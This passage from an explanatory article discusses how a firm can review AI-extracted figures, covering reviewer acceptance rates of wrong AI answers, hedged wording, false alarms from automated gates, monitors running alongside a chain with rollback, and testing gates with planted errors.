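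The model covers one team doing one kind of task, whereas a real firm may have plenty of junior staff but only one expert who can judge a difficult valuation. The firm can still use the formula to cap its output. At 0.8 drafts an hour, the reviewer in the example has time to read each one.

Having time to check doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will reject a wrong answer. In an experiment described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI partner's wrong contributions and 79% of its right ones. If 100 of 1,000 extracted figures were wrong, a reviewer with those acceptance rates would accept 770 figures, 59 of them wrong. The share of errors would fall only from 10% to 7.7%. An analyst with the annual report open should do better, so the warning applies to reviewers who have little more than the AI's answer to go on.

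When the researchers added hedged wording to only the incorrect contributions, acceptance of those fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct ones barely changed. However, placing hedges this accurately requires already knowing which contributions are incorrect.

### False alarms, delay and wrong gates

Less accurate hedges, 69% of which marked real errors, helped less. Acceptance of the wrong contributions they marked was 41% instead of 57%, a difference that could be due to chance. But when they marked correct contributions, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. A gate that raises too many false alarms can therefore lead people to reject good work.

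False alarms are hard to avoid when errors are rare. Suppose a gate catches 90% of wrong figures and also flags 5% of right ones. If 20 of 1,000 figures are wrong, it flags 18 of those and 49 right ones, so almost three-quarters of its alarms are false. At half an hour each, the 67 alarms take a reviewer more than 33 hours, which the firm has to include in the queue.

Automatic checks also cause delay if the chain has to wait for one after every step. Liang and colleagues avoid most of this wait by running the monitor alongside the chain. If the monitor finds an error, the system returns to the saved state and repeats the steps from there. This works for a report that nobody has read yet, but the system can't undo a completed share purchase or take back advice that has already sent a patient home. A chain can therefore keep drafting while the checks run, as long as it waits for the results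 before it acts.

The gate can also be wrong. Suppose the firm's reference database starts to count leases as debt, while the firm's ratio is meant to exclude them. The gate will then replace correct debt figures with wrong ones for every company that has leases. A wrong rule makes the same mistake every time it applies, whereas an unreliable model's mistakes might be scattered. The gate will also mark the wrong figures as checked, so later models have even less reason to recheck them.

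The firm can notice this if each record keeps the original value next to the correction and someone counts the corrections. If the gate changed 2% of figures last week and changes 40% today, the gate is the first thing to examine. A slower drift would be harder to see, so the firm should also test the gate regularly with records whose correct values it already knows. Some should contain planted errors and others should be correct, because a gate that flags everything would pass a test containing only errors.
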